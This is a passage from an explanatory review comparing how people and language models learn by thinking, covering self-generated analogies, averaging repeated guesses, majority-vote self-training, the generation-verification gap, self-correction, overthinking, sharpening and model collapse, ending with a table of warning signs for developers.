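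People compared a game to something outside it in 37 of 144 completed games (25.7%), and models did so in 26 of 119 successful runs (21.8%). One person thought an object was a teleporting pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it did not work that way. One model compared a game to peg solitaire, and another compared a different game to Lights Out, a puzzle about switching off a grid of lights.

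The two rates are close, but with samples of this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 points higher for models to 14 points higher for people. Liu and colleagues checked samples of several other labels by hand and found at least 97% of them correct, but they report no such check for analogies. People may also think of a comparison without saying it, and a model's published reasoning may leave some out.

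The records also include only games the player finished, so they cannot show whether analogies help. The models used harnesses, programs that let a model store what it has seen or build and test its own simulation of the game. Liu and colleagues did not control for how much computing each system used, and they present the comparison as descriptive only.

Unlike learning by thinking, the games showed players whether the analogies they drew from memory were right. The person with the Mario pipe gave up that analogy because of what happened on the screen. A model that trained on its own analogies without such a check could keep a wrong one, as did the students who spread the rays out over time.

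People and models both use familiar cases to make sense of new ones, but research has not shown that they do so in the same way. Lombrozo says it is unclear whether the gains from analogical prompting come from processes like those in people, and the results with irrelevant examples add to the doubt. Liu and colleagues also found that people gave a rough account of how some part of a game worked, leaving out details such as timing, in 50.0% of their games, compared with 14.3% of the models' runs. A rough account is easier to apply to another case, so people may represent the games in a form better suited to analogy. But the models' records also contain code and notes, which require exact numbers, so the difference may lie partly in how people and models report what they think.

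A better test would use games that look familiar but follow unfamiliar rules, which Liu and colleagues recommend for future benchmarks. A learner that aligns relations should abandon an analogy once the relations stop matching, sooner than a learner that relies on appearances.

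## Letting the learner judge its own answers

Every method so far has needed a checker, and the most reliable checkers came from outside the learner, such as an answer key, the rules of chess or the next sentence of a textbook. Often no such checker is available. A student revising alone has to decide for herself whether an answer is good, and a developer with a million questions and no answer key may have only the model to grade its own attempts. Judging its own answers can still help a learner if it draws on knowledge the learner did not use in producing them, even though it adds no new information about the world.

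### Guessing twice

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Participants then had to guess again without warning, some immediately and the rest three weeks later.

People's second guesses were less accurate than their first, but the average of the two was typically more accurate than either. The average had about 6.5% less error than the first guess when people guessed again immediately, and about 16% less when they waited three weeks. Vul and Pashler estimated that guessing again immediately helps about a tenth as much as asking another person, and that guessing again after three weeks helps about a third as much.

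Averaging two guesses helps most when one is too high and the other too low. Suppose the true figure is 32%, and someone guesses 20% and then 50%. The guesses are off by 12 and 18 points, but their average, 35%, is off by only 3. If the guesses had been 45% and then 55%, the average would be off by 18 points, while the first guess alone would be off by 13.

How often that happens depends on how much of the error the two guesses share. Suppose someone's typical error is 10 points, which makes the average squared error 100. Say that 80 of this comes from beliefs that affect every guess, such as a mistaken idea of how big the country is, and 20 from whatever came to mind at the time. The average of n guesses then has a squared error of

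80 + 20/n

Suppose one guess has an average squared error of 100, of which 80 is shared by all the guesses and 20 varies independently between them. Averaging two guesses gives 80 + 20/2 = 90, a typical error of 9.5 points. Averaging a thousand gives about 80, or 8.9 points, and more guesses cannot bring it below 80. If three weeks of forgetting changed the split to 50 and 50, averaging two guesses would give 50 + 50/2 = 75, or 8.7 points.

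Vul and Pashler concluded that a guess is a sample from a range of values that the person finds plausible, so a second guess can draw on knowledge that the first didn't use. The three weeks between guesses gave people time to look up the answers, but that probably doesn't explain the result, since their second guesses were worse than their first. In 2009 Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found a way to avoid the delay. They told people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again on that basis. Averaging the two estimates helped them more than it helped people who simply guessed twice.

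### Judging an argument as if it were someone else's

Averaging works for numbers, but to judge an argument the learner has to find any flaws in it, and people are poor at finding flaws in arguments they have just made. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people do better when they think the argument is someone else's.

In the first experiment, 237 people solved five short logic problems, choosing among five answers and writing down their reasons. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument from another participant, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers presented each person's real answer and argument as another participant's, and told the person they had given a different answer.

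About half of the participants (47%) did not notice that the argument was their own. Among them, 66% of those who had originally been wrong rejected it, compared with 41% of those who had been right. Lombrozo cites this as a case of reasoning that corrects an earlier mistake. A second experiment with 174 people found nearly the same rates, 69% and 43%.

The second experiment also measured how critical people are of arguments they know are their own. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Only 23 of 164 did. Participants abandoned 17% of the wrong answers and 13% of the right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Writing out their reasons hardly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

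The improvement after the swap did not come from thinking alone, because the researchers chose which answer to attribute to each person. Anyone who had been wrong now saw the correct answer labelled as their own. The swap in effect reduced five options to two, one of them correct, so a random choice would have been right half the time. In the first experiment, accuracy among people who missed the swap rose from 41% to 62%, and much of that gain could have come from the narrower choice. The difference between the 66% and 41% rejection rates is better evidence of good judgement, because people who merely stuck with whatever answer they thought was theirs would have rejected valid and invalid arguments equally often.

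Trouche and colleagues explain the result with the theory that reasoning evolved for discussion. In a conversation, a speaker can start with a weak argument and improve it if the listener objects, while a listener who accepts weak arguments will be misled. On this view, people who think alone don't get a listener's objections.

### Students who mark their own work

*The effect of self-assessment on academic performance and the role of explicitness* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2021) pooled 98 results from 26 studies in higher education and found that students who assessed their own work performed better, with an average effect size of g = 0.455. The effect was 0.664 when students also received feedback on their performance from teachers or other students, and 0.213 when they did not. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who self-assessed did better than about 75% of those who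 didn't when feedback was included, and about 58% when it wasn't.

The smaller effect has a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.50, so students who judge their work without feedback may gain nothing. The difference between the two effects is also uncertain, and its interval appears to run from about 0.06 to 0.84. About a quarter of the 98 results were negative.

Feedback can teach students things whether or not they assess themselves, so the larger effect does not show that feedback made them better judges of their own work. The studies that provided feedback may also have differed from the others in other ways. Students without feedback still had an outside signal in all but three of the 98 results, because they had explicit criteria, such as a marking guide. The evidence for unaided self-assessment is therefore even weaker than the effect of 0.213 would imply.

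### Training on the most common answer

Developers can have a model judge its own answers by asking it the same question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Jiaxin Huang and colleagues at Google did this with PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. The model wrote 32 solutions to each training question. Without using an answer key, the researchers kept the solutions that reached the most common answer and fine-tuned the model on them.

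Before training, PaLM solved 56.5% of school mathematics problems when it wrote one solution to each, and 74.4% when it took a vote among many. After training, it solved 73.5% with one solution, so training had stored most of the benefit of voting in the weights. Voting among the trained model's solutions raised this to 82.1%.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), training models on the test questions themselves without the answers.

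1. The model answers each question 64 times.
2. A program finds the most common final answer.
3. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 if it does not.
4. Reinforcement learning on these rewards produces a new version of the model, which answers the questions again, and a new vote sets the rewards.

The table shows the percentage of correct attempts before and after training. AMC is a competition for school pupils that is easier than the AIME, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

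| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before | After | Llama-3.1-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| AMC | 35.6 | 68.1 | 23.3 | 32.3 |
| MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 | 48.6 | 63.7 |
| GPQA | 29.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 34.1 |

Some of the Qwen model's gain probably didn't come from the vote, because random rewards also helped that model a great deal. Random rewards did little for Llama models, so Llama's smaller gains are better evidence that voting helps. Before training, both models scored only a little above the 25% expected from blind guessing on GPQA, so there was little knowledge for the vote to draw on.

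On MATH-500, training the Qwen model on its own votes worked almost as well as training it on the true answers, and also improved its scores on tests it had not practised on. In a run with a smaller model on AMC, the trained model's single attempts beat the original model's vote by more than 20 points. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the vote becoming more accurate as the model improved, which gave better rewards.

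### When the vote is wrong

Whether voting helps depends on how a model's mistakes are spread. Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time and its other attempts are spread evenly over 14 different wrong answers. In 64 attempts, the right answer appears about 19 times and each wrong one about three times. The most common answer is almost always correct, and training on it can raise the model's accuracy far above 30%.

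Suppose the model is instead given the bat-and-ball problem and makes the same mistake as many people. It gives the right answer, 5 cents, 30% of the time, as before, but answers 10 cents 45% of the time. In 64 attempts, the wrong answer appears about 29 times and the right one about 19 times, so the wrong answer wins the vote about nine times in ten. Training then rewards the mistake and penalises correct reasoning. More attempts would make this worse, and with 1,000 the wrong answer would win practically every time.

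Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error mathematically. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the model's chance of being right on one attempt, and let V be the chance that a vote among m attempts differs from the answer the model gives most often. Then

V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

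which shrinks quickly as m grows. The vote is wrong with probability V if ρ is above one half, and 1 − V if it is below. With 65 attempts, V is about 5% for ρ = 0.6 and also for ρ = 0.4. Voting therefore raises the first model's accuracy from 60% to 95% and lowers the second's from 40% to 5%. The model generally cannot tell which case it is in without an outside signal, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one.

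A wrong vote does less harm when the errors are scattered. Suppose that of 20 attempts, three share a wrong answer, two are right, and the other 15 all give different wrong answers. The vote picks the shared wrong answer, but the 15 scattered attempts correctly get zero, so 75% of the rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues found that their Qwen model's votes on the AIME were right only 37% of the time at the start, while 92% of the rewards were correct. The second figure overstates how good the rewards are, since most rewards can be correct even when every rewarded attempt is wrong, as in the example. But an answer with three votes out of 20 may easily lose the next vote. According to *CoRE* (2026), the dangerous case is a systematic mistake that many attempts share.

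A model that trains on its own votes can get worse at many problems even as its average score rises. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems while three small models trained this way. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. They learned to solve only 0.7% that had been beyond them, and got worse at 21.6%. A Llama model with three billion weights got worse at 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems, but its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because it became more reliable on others. A stronger Qwen model, which reliably solved 74.4% of its problems at the start, got worse at only 0.8%.

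On the problems the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the right answer received about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none by the last third. Lin and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems damaged the model's performance on easier ones, which depend on the same weights. Once a wrong answer had the majority, the right one rarely regained it.

Researchers have tried several ways to keep models from learning wrong majority answers. Lin and colleagues track how often the most common answer changes and train more cautiously on unsettled problems, which raised a Qwen model's average score over four tests from 42.3% to 45.5%. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts the most common answer as correct only when agreement is strong. *CoRE* also uses the model's confidence and the links between its attempts, so that a small group of confident, coherent solutions can outweigh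 a larger one. These methods can recover a right answer that loses the vote only if something else in the model's attempts favours it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an external tool to check the attempts. It reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so the vote is least reliable on the questions where a model has most to learn.

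### The gap between generating and verifying

Besides taking a vote among its answers, a model can judge them by reading each one and deciding whether to approve it. *Mind the Gap* (Yuda Song and colleagues, 2024) gives a general measure of whether such judging is useful. This measure, the generation-verification gap, is the average quality of the answers a model keeps after judging them, minus the average quality of all the answers it generated.

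For answers that are simply right or wrong, let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the judge approves, and b the share of wrong answers that it approves. Then

gap = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b] − p

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and it keeps only the answers it approves. If it approves 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, it keeps right answers equal to 32% of its total and wrong answers equal to 30%. About 52% of the answers it keeps (32/62) are then right, a gap of 12 points over its original accuracy. If it approved 80% of the wrong answers too, 40% of the kept answers would be right and the gap would be zero. If it approved 50% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, only 29% of the kept answers would be right, and the gap would be −11 points.

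The gap between the accuracy of the approved answers and that of the model's direct answers is positive only when the model is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one. Training on the approved answers moves the accuracy of the direct answers towards theirs. If the gap is zero, training gives the model more examples of what it already does, including its mistakes, and if the gap is negative, training makes the model worse. A positive gap tends to close as the direct answers improve, and then the gains stop. For the problem that the model got right 30% of the time, voting has a gap of nearly 70 points when the wrong answers are scattered, and a clearly negative one when they are mostly 10 cents.

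The same calculation applies to the people who did the logic problems. In the first experiment, 44 of the 108 people who missed the swap (41%) had originally answered correctly. The 108 people accepted 26 valid arguments and 22 invalid ones, so 54% of the arguments they accepted were valid, 13 points above their original accuracy. When people in the second experiment judged arguments they knew were their own, 63% had started with the right answer and about 64% of the answers they kept were right, a gain of about one point that would give a learner almost nothing to train on.

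A positive gap is possible because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it, as with the prime factors of 8,633. Checking the date of a treaty from memory is no easier than recalling it, because both draw on the same memory. Song and colleagues found that the gap, measured relative to the room for improvement, tended to grow with pretraining compute, so larger models usually have more to gain from judging themselves.

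### Asking a model to correct itself

In 2023, many developers hoped that a model could improve an answer simply by reviewing it. Jie Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked a model to answer a question, then to find problems with its answer, and then to improve the answer based on those problems.

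Huang and colleagues found that models' answers got worse when the models reviewed them without feedback. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, apparently because the request to find problems led it to abandon good answers. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so a model never reviewed an answer that was already right. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key in this way, accuracy rose.

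In Lombrozo's example, GPT-4 did correct itself about 420 and 700, but it had given its first answer without doing the calculation. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the models had already reasoned step by step, so reviewing their answers mostly repeated that process with a hint that something was wrong.

Models have since become better at revising their reasoning, mainly because developers trained them to do it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and the right format. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to stop mid-solution and reconsider its approach, though nobody had shown it how. Many leading models since then reason at length and revise as they go. They need no feedback while answering a question, but they learned to revise from training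 that checked their answers. They show that a model can acquire good judgement from outside signals and then use it without them, as students do when they learn to check their work.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, still conclude that the internal feedback of current models is unreliable. They report that the gains from having a model critique and rewrite its own text level off after a few rounds, and that models often fail to fix a mistake even when someone points out where it is. Most of the studies they cite for this date from 2023 to 2025, so their review is weaker evidence about the best models of 2026.

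### Where a second opinion comes from

People and models both need their judgement to be partly independent of the answer they are judging. For people, the two best-supported ways to get this independence are letting time pass and believing that the answer is someone else's. Waiting three weeks helped Vul and Pashler's participants, presumably because they had forgotten their first guess and how they reached it.

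A model chooses each word partly at random, so its attempts at the same question differ, and a fresh attempt has no access to the earlier ones. In this respect, 64 attempts made in a few seconds are more independent than two guesses a person makes three weeks apart. But every attempt comes from the same weights, so a mistaken belief stored there can affect all of them. Choosing words more randomly makes the answers more varied but does not remove the belief. A model can easily make n very large, which shrinks the 20/n term in the squared error of 80 + 20/n but leaves the 80 unchanged.

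In people, time can also change the 80, because what they happen to remember changes between one guess and the next, and what they know may change too. A model's weights stay the same until someone trains it, and if that training uses only its own outputs, the new version keeps many of the old one's mistakes.

Models, too, seem to find mistakes more easily when an answer is presented as someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui inserted the same mistakes into either the user's message or the model's own answer. When the 14 models he tested could correct a mistake from the user, they failed to correct it in their own answer 64.5% of the time on average. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this difference. Because the mistakes were inserted, the test does not show how well models find mistakes they make themselves. A model that made a mistake because of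 a false belief would probably accept the same mistake from a user.

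## Recognising when more thinking makes the learner worse

A learner that judges its own answers has trouble correcting a false belief, because the belief shapes both the answers and the judgements. More thinking can strengthen the belief, because the learner produces more thoughts that agree with it and mistakes them for evidence. Psychologists have measured this effect in people since the 1970s, and researchers now find related failures in language models.

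### Attitudes that grow stronger with thought

In 1973 the social psychologist Abraham Tesser and a colleague introduced people to a partner who seemed either likeable or dislikeable. Some participants then thought about the partner, while others did something distracting. Those who thought about a likeable partner liked them more than distracted participants did, and those who thought about a dislikeable partner liked them less, though nobody had learned anything new about the partner. Tesser reviewed such findings in 1978 under the name self-generated attitude change.

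Tesser and Cowan (1975), in *Thought and number of cognitions as determinants of attitude change*, suggested that thinking adds beliefs that point the same way as the original attitude. Someone who hears that a stranger is warm and honest will readily infer that he is also generous. The 1973 results fit this account. Participants who had spent time thinking about the partner listed more thoughts that agreed with their attitude than other participants did, and about as many that went against it. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that repetition also plays a part, because people who keep coming back to something may silently repeat their opinion of it each time. The experiments needed only brief reflection, such as the 90 seconds that Valenti and Tesser (1981) gave people in *On the mechanism of thought-induced attitude change*.

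It is reasonable to infer that a pleasant person is generous, but a mistake to count that inference as new evidence. Suppose you think a stranger is equally likely to be pleasant or unpleasant, and he makes a remark that a pleasant person is twice as likely to make as an unpleasant one. The odds that he is pleasant rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. You infer that he is probably generous, then count his generosity as a second piece of evidence, as strong as the remark. The odds become 4:1, or 80%. Counting another inference the same way raises them to 8:1, or 89%, although your only evidence is still the one remark.

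Thinking does not always have this effect. In 1986 Murray Millar and Tesser reported that thought makes an attitude more extreme when a person's beliefs about the object are closely linked, and can make it more moderate when those beliefs are independent. Making up reasons can also teach people something true. Lombrozo describes a child who checks inside his shoes because his family does. When someone asks him why, he says he is looking for spiders. If that is why people there check their shoes, he has learned something useful, because the habit came from people who had met spiders, whereas an attitude based on one remark has no such experience behind it.

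### Imagined events that start to seem real

Imagining an event can make people more confident that it happened to them, which psychologists call imagination inflation. In 1996 Maryanne Garry and colleagues asked people how likely it was that various events had happened to them in childhood. About two weeks later, the participants imagined some of the events that most of them had rated unlikely, such as running to a window, tripping, and putting a hand through the glass. They then rated all the events again. Of those who had imagined the broken window, 24% were more confident than before that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who had not imagined it.

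Ratings near the bottom of a scale have more room to rise than to fall, so some will go up by chance. Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy argued in 2001 that this accounts for the whole effect, because in their experiment ratings of events people had not imagined rose about as much. Garry and colleagues defended the effect the same year. Chance changes should affect imagined and unimagined events alike, so they cannot easily explain the difference between 24% and 12%.

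Another problem with studying childhood events is that researchers do not know what really happened. Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger avoided this in 1998 by using simple actions, such as breaking a toothpick, that participants either did or did not carry out in the laboratory. In a later session, participants imagined some of the actions up to five times. The more often they had imagined an action, the more likely they were to wrongly say they had done it.

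### Rules that hide their exceptions

Explaining why things belong to a category helps people find a broad pattern, as the experiment with robots showed. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested what happens when the pattern has exceptions. Participants classified objects in one experiment and people in the other.

In the version with vehicles, participants guessed which of two labels each vehicle had, were told whether they were right, and repeated the list until they got every label right or ran out of tries. One feature predicted the label correctly for 80% of the vehicles. Another, such as a licence plate, was different for every vehicle, so participants could learn all the labels by memorising the label for each plate. People who explained the labels learned more slowly and made more mistakes, because they kept looking for a rule.

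With ten vehicles, the rule gets eight right and memorising gets all ten. But the rule would be more useful for an eleventh vehicle, whose plate nobody has seen. Explaining therefore helps a learner who will meet new cases but harms one who must get every known case right, including the exceptions.

### Do the same tasks trip up models?

Liu, Geng, Lombrozo and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used findings like these to predict where reasoning would worsen models' performance. They compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned first, on six tasks where psychologists had reported that people do worse when they think in words.

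| Task | What makes people worse | What reasoning did to models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a string of letters follows hidden rules | Trying to put the rules into words | GPT-4o fell from 87.5% to 64.4% |
| Pick out a face seen earlier | Describing the face | GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2% |
| Learn labels that have exceptions | Explaining the labels | GPT-4o needed 12.5 passes through the list, up from 2.9 |
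| Spot that two statements contradict each other | Explaining how both could be true | GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one data set, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% |
| Judge when water will reach the rims of two tilted glasses | Describing the glasses instead of imagining the tilt | No significant change |
| Choose the best of four flats from many facts | Deliberating instead of doing something else | Mostly improved, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising from 81% to 95% when one flat was clearly best |

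The letter strings came from artificial grammars, which are sets of rules about which letters may follow which. A model saw 15 valid strings and then judged whether a new one was valid. Invalid strings differed from valid ones by a single letter. The largest drop in accuracy that Liu and colleagues report is 36.3 percentage points, but it compares OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview with GPT-4o, so part of it may reflect other differences between the two. The 23.1-point drop between GPT-4o without reasoning and GPT-4o with it is better evidence. Reasoning did not lower Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on this task, though it scored only about 66% either way.

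All six models tested on faces did worse after reasoning, and the drop was statistically significant for five. With the vehicles, GPT-4o usually learned every label by the second or third pass when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it still got only about eight of the ten right after 15 passes, which is the number the simple rule covers. The correct labels were in the conversation the whole time. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to match licence plates, GPT-4o did as well with reasoning as without, so it could solve the task but had used the wrong approach.

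Liu and colleagues explain the results by which limits people and models share. Words capture the fine details of a face or an irregular pattern poorly, which affects both people and models when they reason in language. Other human limits don't apply to models. The people in the contradiction study had no training in logic, while models were trained on a great deal of text about it. People could not remember dozens of facts about flats, but the models had all the facts in their input. In the glasses task, people have the advantage of being able to imagine the movement, which models probably can't do.

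Some of the human findings are also better supported than others. In 2014, many laboratories jointly repeated the face experiment and confirmed that describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. But a large replication of the finding about flats, published in 2015, found no benefit from distraction. If careful thought does not harm people on that task, the models' improvement on it fits the parallel between people and models.

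To check that their 50 results were not due to chance, Liu and colleagues drew 50 results at random, 100,000 times, from 378 earlier comparisons of reasoning and direct answers. No draw showed as large an average drop in performance as their own. Human failures are therefore a good place to look for model failures, but they do not reliably predict what will happen on a particular task, since only three of the six clearly carried over to models.

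### What later models show

The models in that study date from 2024. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) compared GPT-4o on artificial grammars with o3-mini, a newer OpenAI model that reasons before answering. GPT-4o was generally more accurate, but the evidence was moderate, and the two models differ in more than whether they reason.

*BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped models with some kinds of common-sense questions and hurt with others. It helped when the model had to work out what a speaker meant beyond the literal words. On some questions about everyday physics, the model's first answer was right, but further reasoning led it to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe, and that moderate reasoning worked best.

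A link between longer reasoning and wrong answers is only weak evidence that extra thinking causes mistakes, because models both write more and make more mistakes on hard questions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones, but the difficulty of the questions could also explain that result. *To Think or Not To Think* offers better evidence, since limiting reasoning tokens reduced the problem.

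Many studies find that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. One explanation is that mistakes accumulate. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and mistakes are never corrected, the chance that every step is right is 90% for ten steps and 37% for 100. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes instead that the model can keep track of only a limited amount of its own text. Models also keep thinking when they should stop. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that some models write tens or hundreds of times more than necessary on trivial problems, and that some set aside a correct answer they have been given and keep reasoning.

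Reasoning can pull a model away from patterns it has absorbed, which isn't always bad. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether reasoning weakens unspoken associations, such as those between social groups and kinds of work. It should if these associations come from the same kind of statistical learning as the artificial grammars. Reasoning weakened them only in some cases, and the parallel with the grammars had important limits.

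### Sharpening the answers a model already prefers

In the cases so far, reasoning made single answers worse without changing the model's weights. Training a model on its own outputs can make similar errors last. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), Audrey Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as sharpening, in which training moves probability onto the answers a model already prefers.

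Suppose a model gives answer A to a question half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. It answers twice, and the developer keeps the answer only if both attempts agree. Both attempts give A with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, B with 0.09 and C with 0.04. The answers kept are therefore A in 0.25 / 0.38 ≈ 65.8% of cases. If training makes the model match this mixture and the developer repeats the process, the probabilities change as follows:

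| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| After one round | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| After two rounds | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| After three rounds | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

If A is right, accuracy nearly doubles. The developer could already have found A by asking the model many times and taking the most common answer, but Huang and colleagues argue that the training is useful because it makes the preferred answer available in one attempt. If B is right, accuracy falls from 30% to under 2%, and the chance that eight attempts include B at least once falls from 94% before training to 12% after three rounds.

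Agreement between attempts adds no evidence about the question. Each round squares the odds between any two answers, as if the learner had counted all its evidence twice. The person who counted one remark as three points in the stranger's favour made the same mistake.

This predicts that a model's typical answer can improve while its range of answers shrinks. In their paper on stopping rules, Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which single attempts became more accurate over several rounds, but the outputs became less varied and the model did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

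### Measuring when a loop has nothing new to offer

In September 2026 Wang and colleagues tracked this decline in a small Qwen model with four billion weights, which they trained on mathematics problems for 15 rounds. To see when the model's own text stopped being useful, they defined its learnable information gain, which measures how much of a round's text differs from the previous round's.

1. After each round, they train a separate and much smaller language model on the questions and answers from that round.
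2. They measure how badly this small model predicts the same text, as an average penalty per token. The penalty is the negative log probability of each token, as in the definition of usable information.
3. They measure how badly it predicts the next round's text.
4. The gain is the second penalty minus the first.

If the new text is just like the old, the two penalties are equal and the gain is zero. If the small model predicted the last round perfectly, the gain would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new text has moved from the old, plus the change in how varied the text is. The gain can therefore fall below zero when the text becomes more repetitive.

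The stopping rule ends training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. If the gains were 0.40, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.01, the threshold would be 0.04 and training would stop after round 4. In the real run, the gain reached zero at round 3 and accuracy peaked at round 4. Wang and colleagues had the model solve each of 500 test problems eight times at several points:

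| Round | Single attempts that were right | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The scores in rounds 2 to 4 are too close to be sure which round was the peak, but the later fall is large. By round 15 the model had lost nearly half of its different ways of reaching a right answer.

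The model declined even though this run had an answer key. The key can filter out wrong answers, but it can't supply a method that the model has stopped using. Sharpening explains why the solutions became less varied, but not fully why single attempts got worse while the key was filtering out wrong answers. Training on a narrowing set of text may also have damaged other abilities stored in the same weights.

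Accuracy rose and then fell in all six training methods the researchers monitored, and the gain dropped below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The same happened with a Llama model on mathematics and the Qwen model on programming. Four common warning signals, including how varied the wording was and how much the rewards varied, fluctuated without predicting the decline.

The gain has practical limits. Stopping when accuracy on labelled questions had not improved for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 47.0% across the six methods, 0.7 points more than stopping by the gain, though the gain needs no labels. When the researchers switched a model from mathematics to programming without retraining the small model, the signal to stop came two rounds after the peak instead of one round before it. The gain also measures whether text is new rather than true, so a model that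 produced a different kind of nonsense each round would never trigger a stop.

### Model collapse

A different kind of decline, model collapse, happens when developers pretrain models on text that earlier models generated. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

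Collapse can happen through sampling alone, whereas sharpening requires something that selects the preferred answers. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a rare fact, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 pages. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. If none does, a new model trained only on those pages cannot learn it. Common facts survive longer, so the text loses its rare content first. Sharpening can raise a model's score for a while, but losing facts this way does not.

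The main reply is that developers do not have to throw the real data away. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new text to everything collected so far. In a simplified mathematical model, replacing the data makes the error due to noise grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the data accumulates, the error after ten generations is

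1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100 ≈ 1.55

times the original, and it never exceeds about 1.64 times, however many generations follow. Keeping the original pages adds no new information about the world, but it lets each model relearn what the previous one lost.

Zhang and colleagues' review of self-improvement cites a 2024 result by Elvis Dohmatob and others that even a very small share of generated text can stop additional data from helping. The error can still stay within a limit, but a model that avoids collapse may do worse than one trained only on real text. Developers may do better than either analysis suggests if they filter generated text or check it against outside evidence, because neither analysis accounts for removing mistakes.

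### Why people usually stop short of collapse

People and models can both become more confident without gaining any evidence, by reusing what they started with. The person with the likeable partner did this, and so did the model that came to answer A 98% of the time. But people usually go on to get new evidence that can correct them. Someone who has thought herself into disliking a partner may find at their next meeting that he is kind. The psychologists kept new information from people for only about 90 seconds, whereas a model in a closed loop gets none for as many rounds as the developer chooses to run.

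This protection is weaker for beliefs that the world rarely tests. Few people will find out whether they broke a window at age six. Thinking can also influence where people look for evidence. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes this problem in an AI agent that could search the web and run code. When the agent reasoned first, it sometimes worded a search to confirm an answer it already favoured, while without reasoning it asked a neutral question and got the right answer. In another case, it decided that an online document was out of reach and never tried to open it.

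A loop can also recover when it gets new material. When their model stopped improving, Wang and colleagues gave it questions from outside collections, similar to the ones it had got wrong. The model wrote its own solutions to these questions, and its average score on mathematics tests rose further, from 53.6% to 55.7%.

### Warning signs to monitor

A developer who trains a model on its own outputs, or lets it reason for longer, can watch for several signs that this is making the model worse. Each sign also has a harmless explanation that is worth ruling out.

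| Warning sign | How to check for it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's attempts agree more, but its accuracy does not rise | Keep a few hundred questions with known answers out of training, and score every version on them | Chance, which moves a score near 50% by about 2.5 points on 400 questions |
| The model has fewer ways of reaching a right answer | Collect eight solutions to each problem and count the different correct ones | The model has dropped clumsy methods and kept good ones |
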